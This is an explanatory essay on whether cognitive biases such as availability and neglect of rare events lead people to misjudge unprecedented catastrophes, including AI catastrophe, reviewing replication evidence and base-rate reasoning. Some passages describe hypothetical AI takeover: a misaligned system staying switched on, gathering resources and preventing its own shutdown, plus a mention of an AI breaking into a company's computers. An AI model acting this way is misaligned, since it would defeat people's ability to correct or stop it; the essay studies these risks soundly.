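# Cognitive biases and the perception of unprecedented catastrophic risks

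## The claim and how to test it

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a stated standard, such as the actual frequency of events or the rules of probability. Psychologists have catalogued such biases since the early 1970s, mostly from experiments about ordinary matters like causes of death, insurance and thesis deadlines. In the 2000s a few writers applied this work to extinction-level events, which would kill all or nearly all people. They claimed that people underrate these dangers because of how they judge risk in general, not because of what they know about asteroids or viruses.

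Richard Posner, an American federal judge and law professor, argued for a version of this claim in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. The standard list of biases that may be responsible is *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), a book chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the dangers of AI. Some later versions of the claim give emotion a larger role. According to Arithmetic of Compassion's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* (2019), concern can shrink as the possible catastrophe grows, an effect the psychologist Paul Slovic calls psychic numbing.

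These claims differ. A person can underestimate the probability of a catastrophe, estimate it correctly but feel too little about the deaths, or have appropriate beliefs and feelings but still leave the problem to someone else. Evidence for one of these failings is not evidence for the others, though writers on the subject often fail to distinguish them.

AI catastrophe means an extinction-level event, or a permanent loss of human control, caused by advanced AI systems. Those who worry about it argue that developers train these systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and that nobody can yet reliably check what aims a trained system has ended up with. If a system whose aims differed from its makers' came to outperform people at planning, persuasion and research, people might be unable to stop it. Staying switched on and gathering resources would help it with almost any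 aim. Other researchers doubt one or more of these steps. Posner set the scenario aside more than two decades ago. *The Big One* (Parson 2007), a long review of his book, reports that he thought super-intelligent machines would need decades of scientific advance before they became a real threat.

### Shortcuts, errors and the right answer

The experimental work goes back to Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, two Israeli psychologists who studied how people judge probabilities without calculating them. They concluded that people use heuristics, mental shortcuts that give quick and often adequate answers but also lead to predictable errors, called biases. In one demonstration, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw a low number and 45% among those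 who saw a high one.

The design works because the experimenter knows what a good answer looks like. A wheel of fortune has nothing to do with the United Nations, so the two groups should have agreed. Without such a standard, a gap between their answers is only a difference of opinion. The EA Forum's *Cognitive bias*, an entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, defines the term as "a systematic deviation from ideal reasoning", which leaves open what the ideal is in a given case.

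Researchers can check beliefs about causes of death against mortality statistics. If someone thinks that accidents kill as many people as disease, the statistics show that disease kills about 16 times as many, according to Yudkowsky's chapter. These statistics provide a base rate, meaning how often an event has happened in comparable past cases, but no such statistics exist for human extinction.

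A second standard is consistency, which we can check without knowing the true probabilities. Anyone who thinks extinction by an engineered virus is more likely than extinction from all causes combined has made a mistake. But this inconsistency shows only that at least one of the two estimates is wrong, not that people underestimate the risk of extinction.

### Posner's case and the missing yardstick

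Posner's book concentrated on four hazards: asteroid impacts, an accident in a particle accelerator, abrupt global warming and bioterrorism. He argued that all four get less attention than their severity warrants, partly for psychological reasons. In a talk summarised in *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Resources for the Future, 2005), he put some of the blame on an "imagination cost" and said such hazards are "too weird for most people to take seriously".

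Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist who had run some of the early experiments on perceived risk, identified the claim's weak point in *Thinking about the indeterminate*, a review for Issues in Science and Technology. He asked how anybody can know that society is doing too little about these risks if nobody knows how big they are. Posner conceded in *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, the last chapter of the book, that we do not know the cumulative risk of disaster today, only that it will be greater in several decades.

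Fischhoff was also uneasy about the psychology. He found that Posner's conclusions often didn't match his own reading of the literature, and that the book seemed to give equal weight to sources of very different quality. He proposed ranking statistical summaries of all the research on a topic highest, followed by reviews by scientists, single results, scholarly essays by non-scientists, and polemics. The ranking is useful here because the case for biased judgement about extinction reached most readers through essays.

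How hard Fischhoff's question bites depends on the hazard. For asteroids there is something close to a yardstick, since astronomers can track the large objects and count old craters. Parson calls this the only one of Posner's four risks whose probabilities anyone can estimate objectively, and gives an average toll of 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year, nearly all of it from the largest and rarest impacts. With a yardstick in hand, Posner could do a calculation that he called inverse cost-benefit analysis. Let *C* be the yearly spending against a catastrophe and *L* the loss if it happens. Then

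*P* = *C* / *L*

is the yearly probability that the spending implies. The United States was spending about $4 million a year on asteroids. Posner priced a two-kilometre strike that killed 1.5 billion people at $3 quadrillion, counting $2 million per life. The implied probability is about 1 in 800 million a year. The estimated probability of such a strike was about 1 in 250,000, some three thousand times higher.

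The case of a possible accelerator accident shows how hard it is to test for bias without a reliable probability to compare people's estimates with. Physicists asked whether colliding nuclei might start a chain reaction that would convert the whole Earth into a different form of matter. Most thought this extremely unlikely on theoretical grounds. But when a team at Brookhaven National Laboratory used the survival of the Moon and other bodies to estimate an upper limit on the yearly probability, its estimates ranged from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500 billion, depending on the assumptions. A member of the public could be wrong by a factor of a million and still give an answer within that range.

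Even the asteroid result is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. Parson points out that the formula compares total spending with total loss and leaves out how much good another dollar would do. If no available measure reduced the risk, the right amount to spend would be zero, however large the danger. In his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Posner later gave reasons for neglect that don't depend on faulty judgement. An event with a yearly probability of 1% has slightly less than a 10% chance of happening within ten years, so a politician with a short term of office will probably be gone before it happens. Officials have limited attention and ignore risks below some threshold. Small countries wait for large ones to pay.

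The risk of AI catastrophe is much more like that of a particle accelerator disaster than that of an asteroid impact, because there are no past events from which to estimate it. The argument that people underestimate this risk therefore relies on analogy. Experiments show a bias where the right answer is known, and the argument assumes that the same bias operates where the answer is unknown. That may well be true, but the experiments do not establish it.

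### Yudkowsky's list

Yudkowsky's chapter appeared in the same volume, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Cirkovic. It covers ten topics. The right-hand column below shows which way each would push someone thinking about extinction, judging by the chapter's own examples.

| Heading in the chapter | What people do | Likely push |
|---|---|---|
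| Availability | Judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind | Down: nobody remembers an extinction |
| Hindsight bias | Think, once they know an outcome, that it was predictable | Down: the future looks less surprising than it will be |
| Black Swans | Trust a past record that happens to lack the rare, enormous event | Down |
| Conjunction fallacy | Find a detailed story likelier than a vaguer one that includes it | Either: vivid dooms and detailed reassurances both gain |
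| Confirmation bias | Look for support for a belief they already hold, and pick at evidence against it | Either, depending on the belief |
| Anchoring and contamination | Let a stray number or a film set the starting point of an estimate | Either |
| Affect heuristic | Let one good or bad feeling settle both the risks and the benefits of a technology | Down for technologies they like, up for the rest |
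| Scope neglect | Value saving many lives little more than saving few | Down, but in concern and not in probability |
| Overconfidence | Hold estimates with more certainty than their record justifies | Either |
| Bystander apathy | Act less readily when others are present | Down, but in action and not in belief |

Five of the ten biases have no fixed direction, and two of the other five don't concern how probable people think extinction is. In the chapter's conclusion, Yudkowsky gives an example of his own error, from a time when he made up overly detailed scenarios. He once gave a 90% chance of artificial intelligence arriving between 2005 and 2025, with the peak in 2018, but by the time of the chapter he regarded the statement as "complete gibberish". The chapter has no separate heading for Posner's point about weirdness, later called the absurdity heuristic, and it covers optimism only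 through the research on planning.

Yudkowsky's chapter makes more cautious claims than its reputation might suggest. On availability, he writes only that people "may tend" to underestimate the risk of extinction. He closes with a warning about using psychology to win arguments, and he admits that there was not yet any experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk. He is much more confident in the experiments he cites. He wrote that readers who suspected bad design should go to the primary literature, because researchers had already tried the obvious variations and the results were "found to be robust".

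That sentence was already in Yudkowsky's draft of 31 August 2006, and it was a fair report of what psychologists believed at the time. Experimenters had paid people for correct answers, told them about the bias in advance and tested experts as well as students. The biases mostly persisted. These checks address whether participants misunderstood the question or did not try, but they cannot show how many similar experiments had failed and gone unpublished.

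### The replication crisis

Around 2011, psychologists began to take seriously the file drawer problem, the tendency for studies that find no effect to go unpublished. That year a leading journal published experiments that used the field's usual methods and seemed to show students sensing events before they happened. Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn also showed that year how easily a researcher can produce a false positive by choosing, after seeing the data, when to stop collecting and which measures to report. Small samples made this worse, and journals preferred positive results. The remedy was to replicate studies, repeating them with new participants to see whether the results recurred.

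In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers, reported the results of repeating 100 published psychology studies. Only 36% of the repeats passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, compared with 97% of the originals. The effects in the repeats were, on average, about half as large as in the originals.

The size of an effect matters here almost as much as its existence. A common measure is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, or typical spread, within a group. Men are about 14 centimetres taller than women on average, and heights within each sex have a standard deviation of about 7 centimetres, so *d* is about 2, a difference anyone can see in a crowd. Jacob Cohen suggested calling 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With a *d* of 0.2, the two groups overlap almost completely, so knowing a person's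 group does very little to predict their score. A bias of this size may be real and still explain little about why a whole society neglects something.

The classic biases have replicated better than much of the field. Many Labs, a 2014 project, retested 13 effects with more than 6,000 participants, and anchoring was at least as strong as in the original work. The replication crisis therefore does not discredit Yudkowsky's list as a whole, but each bias on it now has to be assessed separately.

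### Three questions for every mechanism

A bias can help explain why people underrate the risk of AI catastrophe only if the finding replicates, the bias also affects judgments about AI catastrophe, and it leads people to underestimate the risk rather than overestimate it. A bias can easily meet some of these conditions without meeting all three.

A large replication of the original experiment is stronger evidence than many small studies that found the same effect, and the size of the effect matters as well as whether it exists.

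Transfer means that a finding about familiar, repeated or personal risks also holds for a single, collective and unprecedented one. Yudkowsky gives a reason to doubt this, probably without intending to. He noticed that people who would never hurt a child will calmly discuss the end of humanity, and he suggested that catastrophes above a certain size trigger "a different mode of thinking". His evidence was anecdotal, but if he was right, experiments on flood insurance and polluted lakes may be a poor guide to how people respond to the risk of extinction, because the participants were thinking in their ordinary mode.

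Direction is the easiest of the three to forget, because readers who already think that people underrate extinction tend to see each new bias as another reason why. Some research suggests that people can also overrate unlikely dangers. The essay *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* argues that people tend to take too much precaution when a very improbable loss stirs strong emotion. Parson similarly reports, from studies of risk perception, that people ignore small probabilities unless the hazard is unknown, uncontrollable or dreaded, in which case they tend to overestimate them. An AI catastrophe would be all three, so people who have the danger vividly in mind might well exaggerate it, while everyone else gives it no thought.

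## Availability: judging risk by what comes to mind

Yudkowsky's list begins with the availability heuristic, which Tversky and Kahneman (1973) named in *Availability* and tested in ten studies. For example, a woman who wants to know how common divorce is in her town might try to recall divorced acquaintances, and conclude that divorce is common if many come to mind quickly.

The shortcut often works because repetition strengthens memory, so people generally recall common things more easily than rare ones. But fame, vividness and recency also strengthen memory, so anyone who judges frequency by ease of recall will overestimate how common famous, vivid or recent things are.

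People can estimate how many examples they could recall without recalling them all. In one of the ten studies, participants had seven seconds to guess how many flowers, Russian novelists or other members of a category they could name in two minutes. Across 16 categories, the average guesses had a correlation of 0.93 with the numbers that other participants actually produced, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

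Since nobody remembers an extinction, the same kind of search would make extinction seem unlikely. The argument depends on how strongly recall affects judgements of frequency, and on whether it does so for events nobody has seen.

### Letters and famous names

In the best-known experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of the letters K, L, N, R and V appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words, leaving out words of fewer than three letters. All five are more common in third place, and K is about twice as common there. But words that begin with K come to mind more easily than words with K in third place, such as *like* or *ask*, and 105 of the 152 people chose first place for most of the letters. The median estimate for every letter was that it comes first twice as often as third. In a variant of the test, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

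In another experiment, participants heard recorded lists of 39 names. Each list had 19 famous people of one sex (for example, women such as Elizabeth Taylor) and 20 less famous people of the other. Some participants wrote down the names they could remember, recalling an average of 12.3 famous names and 8.4 of the others. Another 99 participants judged whether they had heard more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

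In 2016 Many Labs 3, a successor to the Many Labs project, repeated the letter experiment, and the result depends on which of the participants' answers are used. Of 3,088 people, 1,612 (52%) chose first place for most of the letters, compared with 69% in the original. The effect was *d* = 0.09, compared with 0.82 in the original. But participants also estimated how many times more often each letter appears in one place than in the other, and those estimates favoured first place with a *d* of 0.50. This can happen if the people who chose first place gave more lopsided estimates than the people who chose third. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists the experiment as a success and quotes only the larger effect. A fairer description is that the bias recurred, but that the choice between first and third place, which made the experiment famous, was close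 to even.

### A rival explanation of the letter experiment

The choice of letters is also a problem. Of the 20 consonants in English, 12 are more common in first place than in third, but Tversky and Kahneman tested only five consonants, all more common in third place. Someone who knew that most consonants are more common in first place, and assumed this was true of all five, would get every one wrong without searching memory for any words.

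Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, tested a wider range of letters, including vowels, with 581 German-speaking participants in three studies. They asked how often letters appear in first and second place. They began by measuring availability, which the original experiment had only assumed. They gave 131 students ten seconds at a time to write down words with a given letter in first or second place, and timed another 20 students as they tried to think of a single word. On both measures, and for every letter, words with the letter in first place were at least as easy to think of as words with it in second. People judging by availability should therefore have favoured first place, or been undecided, for every letter.

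They didn't. Their estimates rose and fell with the true frequencies, though they were less extreme. Sedlmeier and colleagues had a formula for this pattern:

*estimate* = *actual* − 0.7 × (*actual* − 50%)

Here *actual* is the number of times a letter appears in first place, as a percentage of its appearances in first or second place. For G, the true figure in German is 98.9% and the formula gives about 65%. For C, the true figure is about 10% and the formula gives just under 40%. On this account, people keep a rough tally of letters as they read, and its imprecision pulls their estimates towards the middle. Participants who had just spent several minutes listing words, which ought to have encouraged them to judge by recall, gave slightly higher estimates for first place but ranked the letters in the same order.

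However, blurring alone cannot explain the original result. The formula moves an estimate towards 50% but never past it, and most of Tversky and Kahneman's participants ended up on the wrong side of 50%. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that those participants may not have excluded one-letter and two-letter words, which have a first letter but no third. They also cite an English study by Peter White, whose participants judged eight of ten consonants correctly. The two they got wrong, K and L, were also the only letters that Many Labs 3 participants clearly misplaced.

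So the letter experiment is weaker evidence for availability than its fame suggests. The experiment with names is better evidence because Tversky and Kahneman controlled what people heard and measured what they could recall. Still, it shows only that recall distorts people's impression of a recording lasting less than 90 seconds.

### How much comes to mind, and how easily

When people search their memory, they get both examples and a sense of how hard the examples were to find. *availability heuristic considered ambiguous*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the older experiments cannot separate the two because they usually go together.

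*Ease of Retrieval as Information* (Schwarz, Bless and colleagues, 1991) tested whether people judge by how easily examples come to mind or by how many they recall. Participants recalled either six or twelve occasions on which they had behaved assertively, then rated how assertive they were. Those who recalled twelve had more evidence but had struggled to find it, and they rated themselves as less assertive than those who recalled six. According to Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998), the result reversed when the researchers played distracting music. People could then blame the music for the difficulty, and they relied on the number of examples instead.

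In *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) statistically combined the results of 263 studies with the same design in a meta-analysis. They found a medium-sized effect, which shrank by up to a third when they allowed for unpublished studies that found no effect. People's own reports of how easily things came to mind accounted for only a third to a half of the effect, so something else probably contributed too.

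But the effect did not appear in two large attempts to repeat the original experiment. Yeager and colleagues (2019) repeated 12 experiments with a nationally representative sample, and the assertiveness experiment, with 1,323 participants, was the only one whose result they did not reproduce. Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer, in *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context*, tried to apply the effect to witnesses' confidence and also repeated the assertiveness experiment with 661 people. In three of their four studies, people who had to recall more examples found the task harder, but the researchers found no sign that this changed ratings of confidence or assertiveness.

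Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), a blog post by a sceptic of this research, offers an explanation for the conflict. The meta-analysis gave small studies as much weight as large ones, so seven results with fewer than ten participants each strongly influenced the total. Six of the seven came from one dissertation on 198 children, which the meta-analysis had split into many tiny studies. When the blogger weighted the results by sample size and corrected for publication bias, the average effect was practically zero. In a new count of 128 published tests, 83% were statistically significant, but the blogger's model implied that only about 8% would be if researchers had published every test they ran.

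The author had doubted the effect before doing the analysis, and corrections for publication bias depend heavily on their assumptions. But the two large replications don't depend on any such correction, and their results agree with the blog's conclusion. Together they are better evidence than many small studies that journals may have selected for their results.

Replication Index does, however, pick out a few studies with stronger results, on such questions as how expensive a shop is, and suggests that ease of recall may count for more when people have little settled knowledge to go on. Most people know their own character fairly well but have never formed an opinion about AI catastrophe, so the effect might still hold for that topic. If it does, people who have to list ten ways in which AI could kill everyone might come away less worried than people who have to list two.

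The argument about extinction holds whether people judge risk by how easily examples come to mind or by how many they can recall. Someone who searches for past extinctions finds no examples, so both lead to the same conclusion.

### Causes of death

As evidence, most writers on risk cite a 1978 study in which Sarah Lichtenstein and four colleagues, including Slovic and Fischhoff, asked people how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. People seemed to overestimate dramatic causes, such as tornadoes, floods and homicide, and to underestimate quiet ones, such as diabetes, asthma and stroke. The researchers found a similar pattern in a year's coverage by a local daily newspaper, which never mentioned 19 of the causes. Homicide killed 23% fewer people than suicide but received 9.6 times as many reports and 15 times as much space.

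Barbara Combs and Slovic followed this up in 1979 by counting reports of deaths in two newspapers. People's errors correlated at 0.85 and 0.89 with the newspapers' selective reporting, a result Yudkowsky's chapter cites as evidence for the availability heuristic. The natural explanation is that people remember the murders and tornadoes they read about in newspapers and judge frequency by what they remember.

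Textbooks repeated this story for decades, but Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, points out that Lichtenstein and colleagues never tested it statistically. They drew a line through the data to show how estimates generally rose with the true number of deaths, looked at which causes lay above or below it, and noticed that those above seemed sensational.

Pachur searched more than 800 articles for attempts to repeat the study. He found only two that had measured both people's judgements and media coverage for the same causes of death, and he had worked on both. He classed 22 of the causes as dramatic and 17 as quiet, based on how the 1970s papers described them, and left out two that those papers had not described either way. He then ranked the causes by number of deaths, by media coverage and by people's estimates. If the media exaggerate dramatic causes, those causes should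 rank higher by coverage than by deaths, and if people exaggerate them too, they should also rank higher by estimates than by deaths.

The table gives a Bayes factor for each dataset, which measures how much better the data fit a model with a difference between dramatic and quiet causes than a model without one. A factor of 10 favours a difference by ten to one, and 0.1 favours no difference by ten to one. Pachur treats anything between one third and 3 as inconclusive.

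| Dataset | Country | People | Difference in media coverage | Difference in people's judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) | United States | 74 | 747 | 8.2 |
| Hertwig and colleagues (2005) | Germany | 45 | 1.9 | 0.22 |
| Pachur and colleagues (2012) | Switzerland | 85 | 15,941 | 0.22 |
| All three together | | 204 | 2,430 | 0.14 |

Coverage favoured dramatic causes in all three countries. The German evidence, which looks weak in the table, was very strong when Pachur replaced his two categories with 250 people's ratings of how dramatic each cause was. People's judgements were distorted in the same way only in the original study. Across the three datasets, coverage moved dramatic causes up a list of 41 by roughly ten places relative to quiet ones, while people's judgements moved them up by about one.

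Pachur also examined what people might base their estimates on. All three studies had asked participants how many deaths from each cause they could recall among their family, friends and acquaintances. These recollections predicted participants' estimates in every dataset, with a combined Bayes factor of about 120. Media coverage predicted the estimates only in the original study, and the combined evidence was about six to one against any link. People seem to know that newspapers are a poor guide to how others die, and to give more weight to deaths in their own circle. This is sensible, because those deaths followed the national statistics somewhat more closely than media coverage did.

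This is still a form of availability, since people are judging by examples they remember. But it contradicts the idea that they use whatever comes to mind, regardless of where it came from.

The subtitle of Pachur's paper, "Biased media, but unbiased minds", slightly overstates his findings. He found eight more datasets that had measured judgements but not coverage. With all 11 combined, the evidence still leaned towards no difference between dramatic and quiet causes, but it was inconclusive. When he used the ratings of drama, the combined estimate was small but reliably above zero. The studies that included media coverage were also small, and rankings cannot detect errors that leave the order unchanged. So people may slightly overestimate dramatic deaths, but their estimates are far less distorted than newspaper coverage. Pachur adds that coverage may still affect how worried people are,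 or what they want governments to address, even if it barely affects their estimates of how many people die.

### Floods

Floods are a closer parallel to extinction, because the people at risk have to prepare for something worse than they have seen. Tversky and Kahneman quote a 1962 monograph by the geographer Robert Kates, who studied how people on flood plains respond to the hazard and described them as "very much prisoners of their experience". The size of recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses they thought worth worrying about. Kates believed flood control suffered because people could not imagine floods unlike any that had already happened.

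Kates observed this in the field, and other explanations are possible. A manager may prepare for the largest flood on record because the budget is limited or no better figure is available. But the observation concerns the size of an event, which experiments on availability rarely address. People on a flood plain know that floods happen, but if Kates was right, they wrongly assume that the next one will be no worse than those they remember.

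Later data show that the effect of experience can fade quickly. The economist Justin Gallagher, in *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014), tracked flood insurance across the United States. The number of policies jumped in the year after a flood and then steadily fell back to its previous level. It rose about a third as much in communities that had not flooded but shared a television market with one that had.

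The initial jump may be a sensible response, since a flood can give residents new information about their risk. The decline is harder to justify, because the risk does not fall as people forget the flood. Gallagher found that the data best fitted a model in which people learn reasonably from floods but forget older ones or never hear about them. The response in neighbouring communities also suggests that news can change what people do. Pachur found that news has little effect on people's estimates of deaths, but the two findings are compatible because buying insurance also depends on concern.

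### What availability predicts about AI

None of these studies included questions about AI. Lichtenstein and colleagues left obscure and unfamiliar causes of death off their list, along with causes whose toll varied greatly from year to year, so they would have excluded an AI catastrophe for both reasons.

The usual prediction is that people search their memories for an AI catastrophe, find none and conclude that the risk is low. Pachur's findings fit this, since nobody knows anyone who died in an AI takeover. But participants in the experiments misjudged the lists of names because their memories misrepresented what they had heard, whereas people who can't remember an AI catastrophe are remembering accurately, because there hasn't been one. If they underestimate the danger, their mistake is to infer "it is unlikely" from "it has never happened". The experiments on availability don't test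 that inference, which can fail because a short record may have missed a rare event.

The prediction also applies equally to every kind of extinction. If people worry more about nuclear war than about AI, availability can explain the difference only through lesser events they treat as examples, such as Hiroshima, or through what they can imagine.

At the end of their paper, Tversky and Kahneman suggest that when an event seems so unusual that the past is no guide, people try to construct a story that leads to it from the present. They judge the event nearly impossible if no plausible story comes to mind, and likely if one story is particularly compelling. People also tend to consider only simple stories, in which most things stay as they are. In a conflict, they pay more attention to their own plans than to their opponent's, so they underestimate the opponent's initiative.

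This could apply directly to AI. A person who asks how an AI system could ever defeat humanity may picture the system making one move and people responding by switching it off. They stop there because they have not imagined what a capable opponent would do to prevent the shutdown. But Tversky and Kahneman presented these ideas as speculation, and none of their ten studies tested them.

Their account can also predict that people will overestimate catastrophic risks. They write that many readers must have found an accidental nuclear war more likely after watching a film about one, and films about hostile machines could have the same effect. They also suggest that people preoccupied with an extreme outcome, good or bad, will come to think it more likely than it is. By that reasoning, a researcher who thinks about AI catastrophe every day may overestimate its probability, while someone who has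 never thought about it may underestimate it. Availability cascades, in which public concern and media coverage reinforce each other, could spread an overestimate much more widely.

People would remember smaller AI incidents, and the flood studies suggest two ways they might respond. Gallagher's data suggest that concern would rise after an incident and then fade unless another followed. Kates's observation suggests that people would prepare for nothing worse than the worst incident so far. Both could happen at once, because people can expect another incident without expecting it to be worse. Polls from before and after the AI incidents of 2026 would test this more directly than any comparison with floods, provided they asked about extinction separately from lesser harms. After an AI system broke into a company's computers, for example, people might expect more break-ins and spend money on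 preventing them, without thinking a permanent loss of human control had become more likely.

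## Estimating an event that has never happened

Reasoning from "it has never happened" to "it is unlikely" can go wrong in two ways. First, people who learn about a risk from experience tend to act as if rare events were even rarer than they are, a bias psychologists have measured. Second, there is no experience of extinction to learn from, so even someone free of every error on Yudkowsky's list would have no past AI catastrophes to count.

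### Learning from experience

A medicine leaflet gives the risk of side effects in numbers, but people deciding whether to back up a hard drive usually have only their own experience to go on. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) compared choices based on descriptions of risk with choices based on experience.

One of the problems offered $3 for certain or an 80% chance of $4. Some participants read those figures. Others saw two buttons on a screen and could click them for free, as often as they liked, to learn what each one paid before making one choice for real money. Most of those who read the figures took the certain $3, while most of those who clicked chose the gamble. When the same amounts were losses, most readers gambled and most clickers accepted the certain loss. In both versions, the clickers chose as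 if the outcome with a 20% chance mattered less than it should, and the readers chose as if it mattered more. The readers' pattern belongs with the biases that exaggerate danger.

Simple arithmetic accounts for much of this. If an event has a 1% chance of happening each time someone looks, the chance that it is absent from 20 observations is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

Suppose an event has a 1% chance of occurring in each observation. If 100 people each make 20 observations, about 82 of them will never see the event and may conclude that it doesn't happen. The other 18 will see it at least once and, if they go by what they saw, will estimate its probability at 5% or more. The average of all 100 estimates would be about right, but most would be too low and the rest far too high. It takes about 300 observations to have a 95% chance of seeing the event at least once.

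Craig Fox and Liat Hadar suggested in 2006 that this sampling error explained the whole result. If they were right, the clickers had no special attitude to rare events and had just seen too few of them. Barron and Ursino (2013) set out to answer this objection in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*.

The best evidence on this comes from *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018), which combined more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. It used raw data from 25 of the 29 suitable articles, rather than published averages. The gap between choices based on description and choices based on experience was robust, though its size depended on the type of problem. Its largest cause was that people stopped sampling too soon to see every possible outcome, but some of the gap remained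 when sampling error had almost disappeared. In problems with one safe and one risky option, there were signs that people also weighted probabilities differently when they had learned them from experience.

The finding has therefore been replicated, and it points towards underestimation. It is less certain that it applies to unprecedented catastrophes. Olschewski et al. (2023) note in *The future of decisions from experience* that most of this research uses a simplified task in which people choose repeatedly between two options and get numerical feedback. According to *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, these experiments count any outcome with less than a 20% chance as rare, and researchers have usually studied rare outcomes separately from extreme ones. Extinction would be both rare and extreme, and nobody would survive to learn from it.

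The experiments fit one part of the AI case quite well. Someone who has used a chatbot a thousand times without harm may feel safer because of that experience. But the experiments give no reason to expect people to underweight AI catastrophe when they know of it only from a description, such as a newspaper article.

### Laplace's rule and the choice of record

If an event has not happened in *n* years of observation, its observed frequency is zero, but it would be reckless to conclude from a short record that its probability is also zero. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to avoid that conclusion.

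Let *p* be the probability of the event in any one year, and suppose that it never changes. Before the watch begins, treat every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. The chance of *n* quiet years in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so after *n* quiet years each value of *p* is plausible in proportion to that chance. The estimate for next year is the average of *p*, weighted in this way:

*estimate* = ∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p*

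with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The second integral equals 1/(*n* + 1). The first equals 1/(*n* + 1) − 1/(*n* + 2), which simplifies to 1/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)). Dividing one by the other leaves

*estimate* = 1/(*n* + 2)

Adding two imaginary years to the record, one with the event and one without, gives this answer. The same reasoning gives *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1) as the chance of at least one event in the next *m* years.

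To apply the rule to AI catastrophe, someone has to decide when the watch began.

| Start of the record | *n* | Chance next year | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of ChatGPT, 2022 | 4 | 1 in 6 | 2 in 3 |
| Founding of AI as a research field, 1956 | 70 | 1 in 72 | About 1 in 8 |
| Origin of our species | 200,000 | 1 in 200,002 | About 1 in 20,000 |

The highest and lowest estimates for next year differ by a factor of more than 33,000, even though every row has a count of zero catastrophes. The difference comes from the choice of reference class, the set of past cases treated as comparable, rather than from errors of memory or arithmetic.

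None of the three is a good choice. Laplace's rule works only if the years are alike, and they aren't. The 200,000 years include almost no years with computers in them, and the programs of 1956 could not have taken control of anything. Even the systems of 2022 and 2026 differ a great deal. If the danger begins only when AI systems can outplan people, and they cannot do so yet, then *n* is zero and the rule gives a probability of 1 in 2. That figure is just the average of the probabilities that Laplace treated as equally plausible at the start. This starting assumption hardly matters after 200,000 quiet years, but after only four it largely determines the answer. So "1 in 6" is not a reason to think that AI will probably kill everyone within a decade.

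Counting deaths instead of years doesn't help. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend fitted to the deaths AI has caused so far would probably imply a very low chance of extinction. But that trend would describe current systems, not the future ones people worry about.

Forecasters often face a milder form of this problem. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, quote an example from Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting. When people asked in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, no country had ever done so, but a forecaster could still treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency, and look up how often those happen. For AI catastrophe, people have proposed comparisons with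 animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether developers will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it, which is what people mainly disagree about.

### What our survival does show

The long record of human survival is useful for a different question. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used it to limit the risk from all natural causes together, including any that nobody has thought of. If the yearly extinction rate is *μ*, the chance of surviving for *t* years is

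*e*^(−*μt*)

Fossils show that modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If the risk of extinction had been 1 in 14,000 a year, our chance of surviving that long would have been about one in a million, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat higher rates as practically ruled out. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been one in ten, which makes higher rates unlikely but not absurd. If the record starts with the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the rate that gives a one in ten chance of survival falls to 1 in 870,000 a year.

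These figures are upper limits, not estimates, and they agree with other evidence. Typical mammal species and other human species have gone extinct at rates below the limit. *Homo erectus*, for example, lasted more than 1.7 million years. The worst volcanic eruption of the past two million years happened about 74,000 years ago, and people in South Africa thrived before and after it.

The calculation covers only dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk over that time. Our ancestors faced asteroids every year for 200,000 years but never faced nuclear weapons or AI, so their survival is no evidence about the risk from nuclear weapons or AI. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to show how quickly a new danger could exceed their limit. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". If only one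 nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk of extinction that year was, by his estimate, more than four times their most cautious limit.

The result shows that nature is fairly safe, so if we face a high risk of extinction this century, most of that risk comes from things people have made. It doesn't show that AI is dangerous, but it undermines the common reassurance that humanity will survive AI because it has survived everything so far.

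### The anthropic shadow

Any argument from survival has an apparent flaw, because survivors will see an unbroken record whether the world is safe or their ancestors were lucky. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) used the title phrase for the histories that no survivor could observe, and argued that these cause us to underestimate natural dangers.
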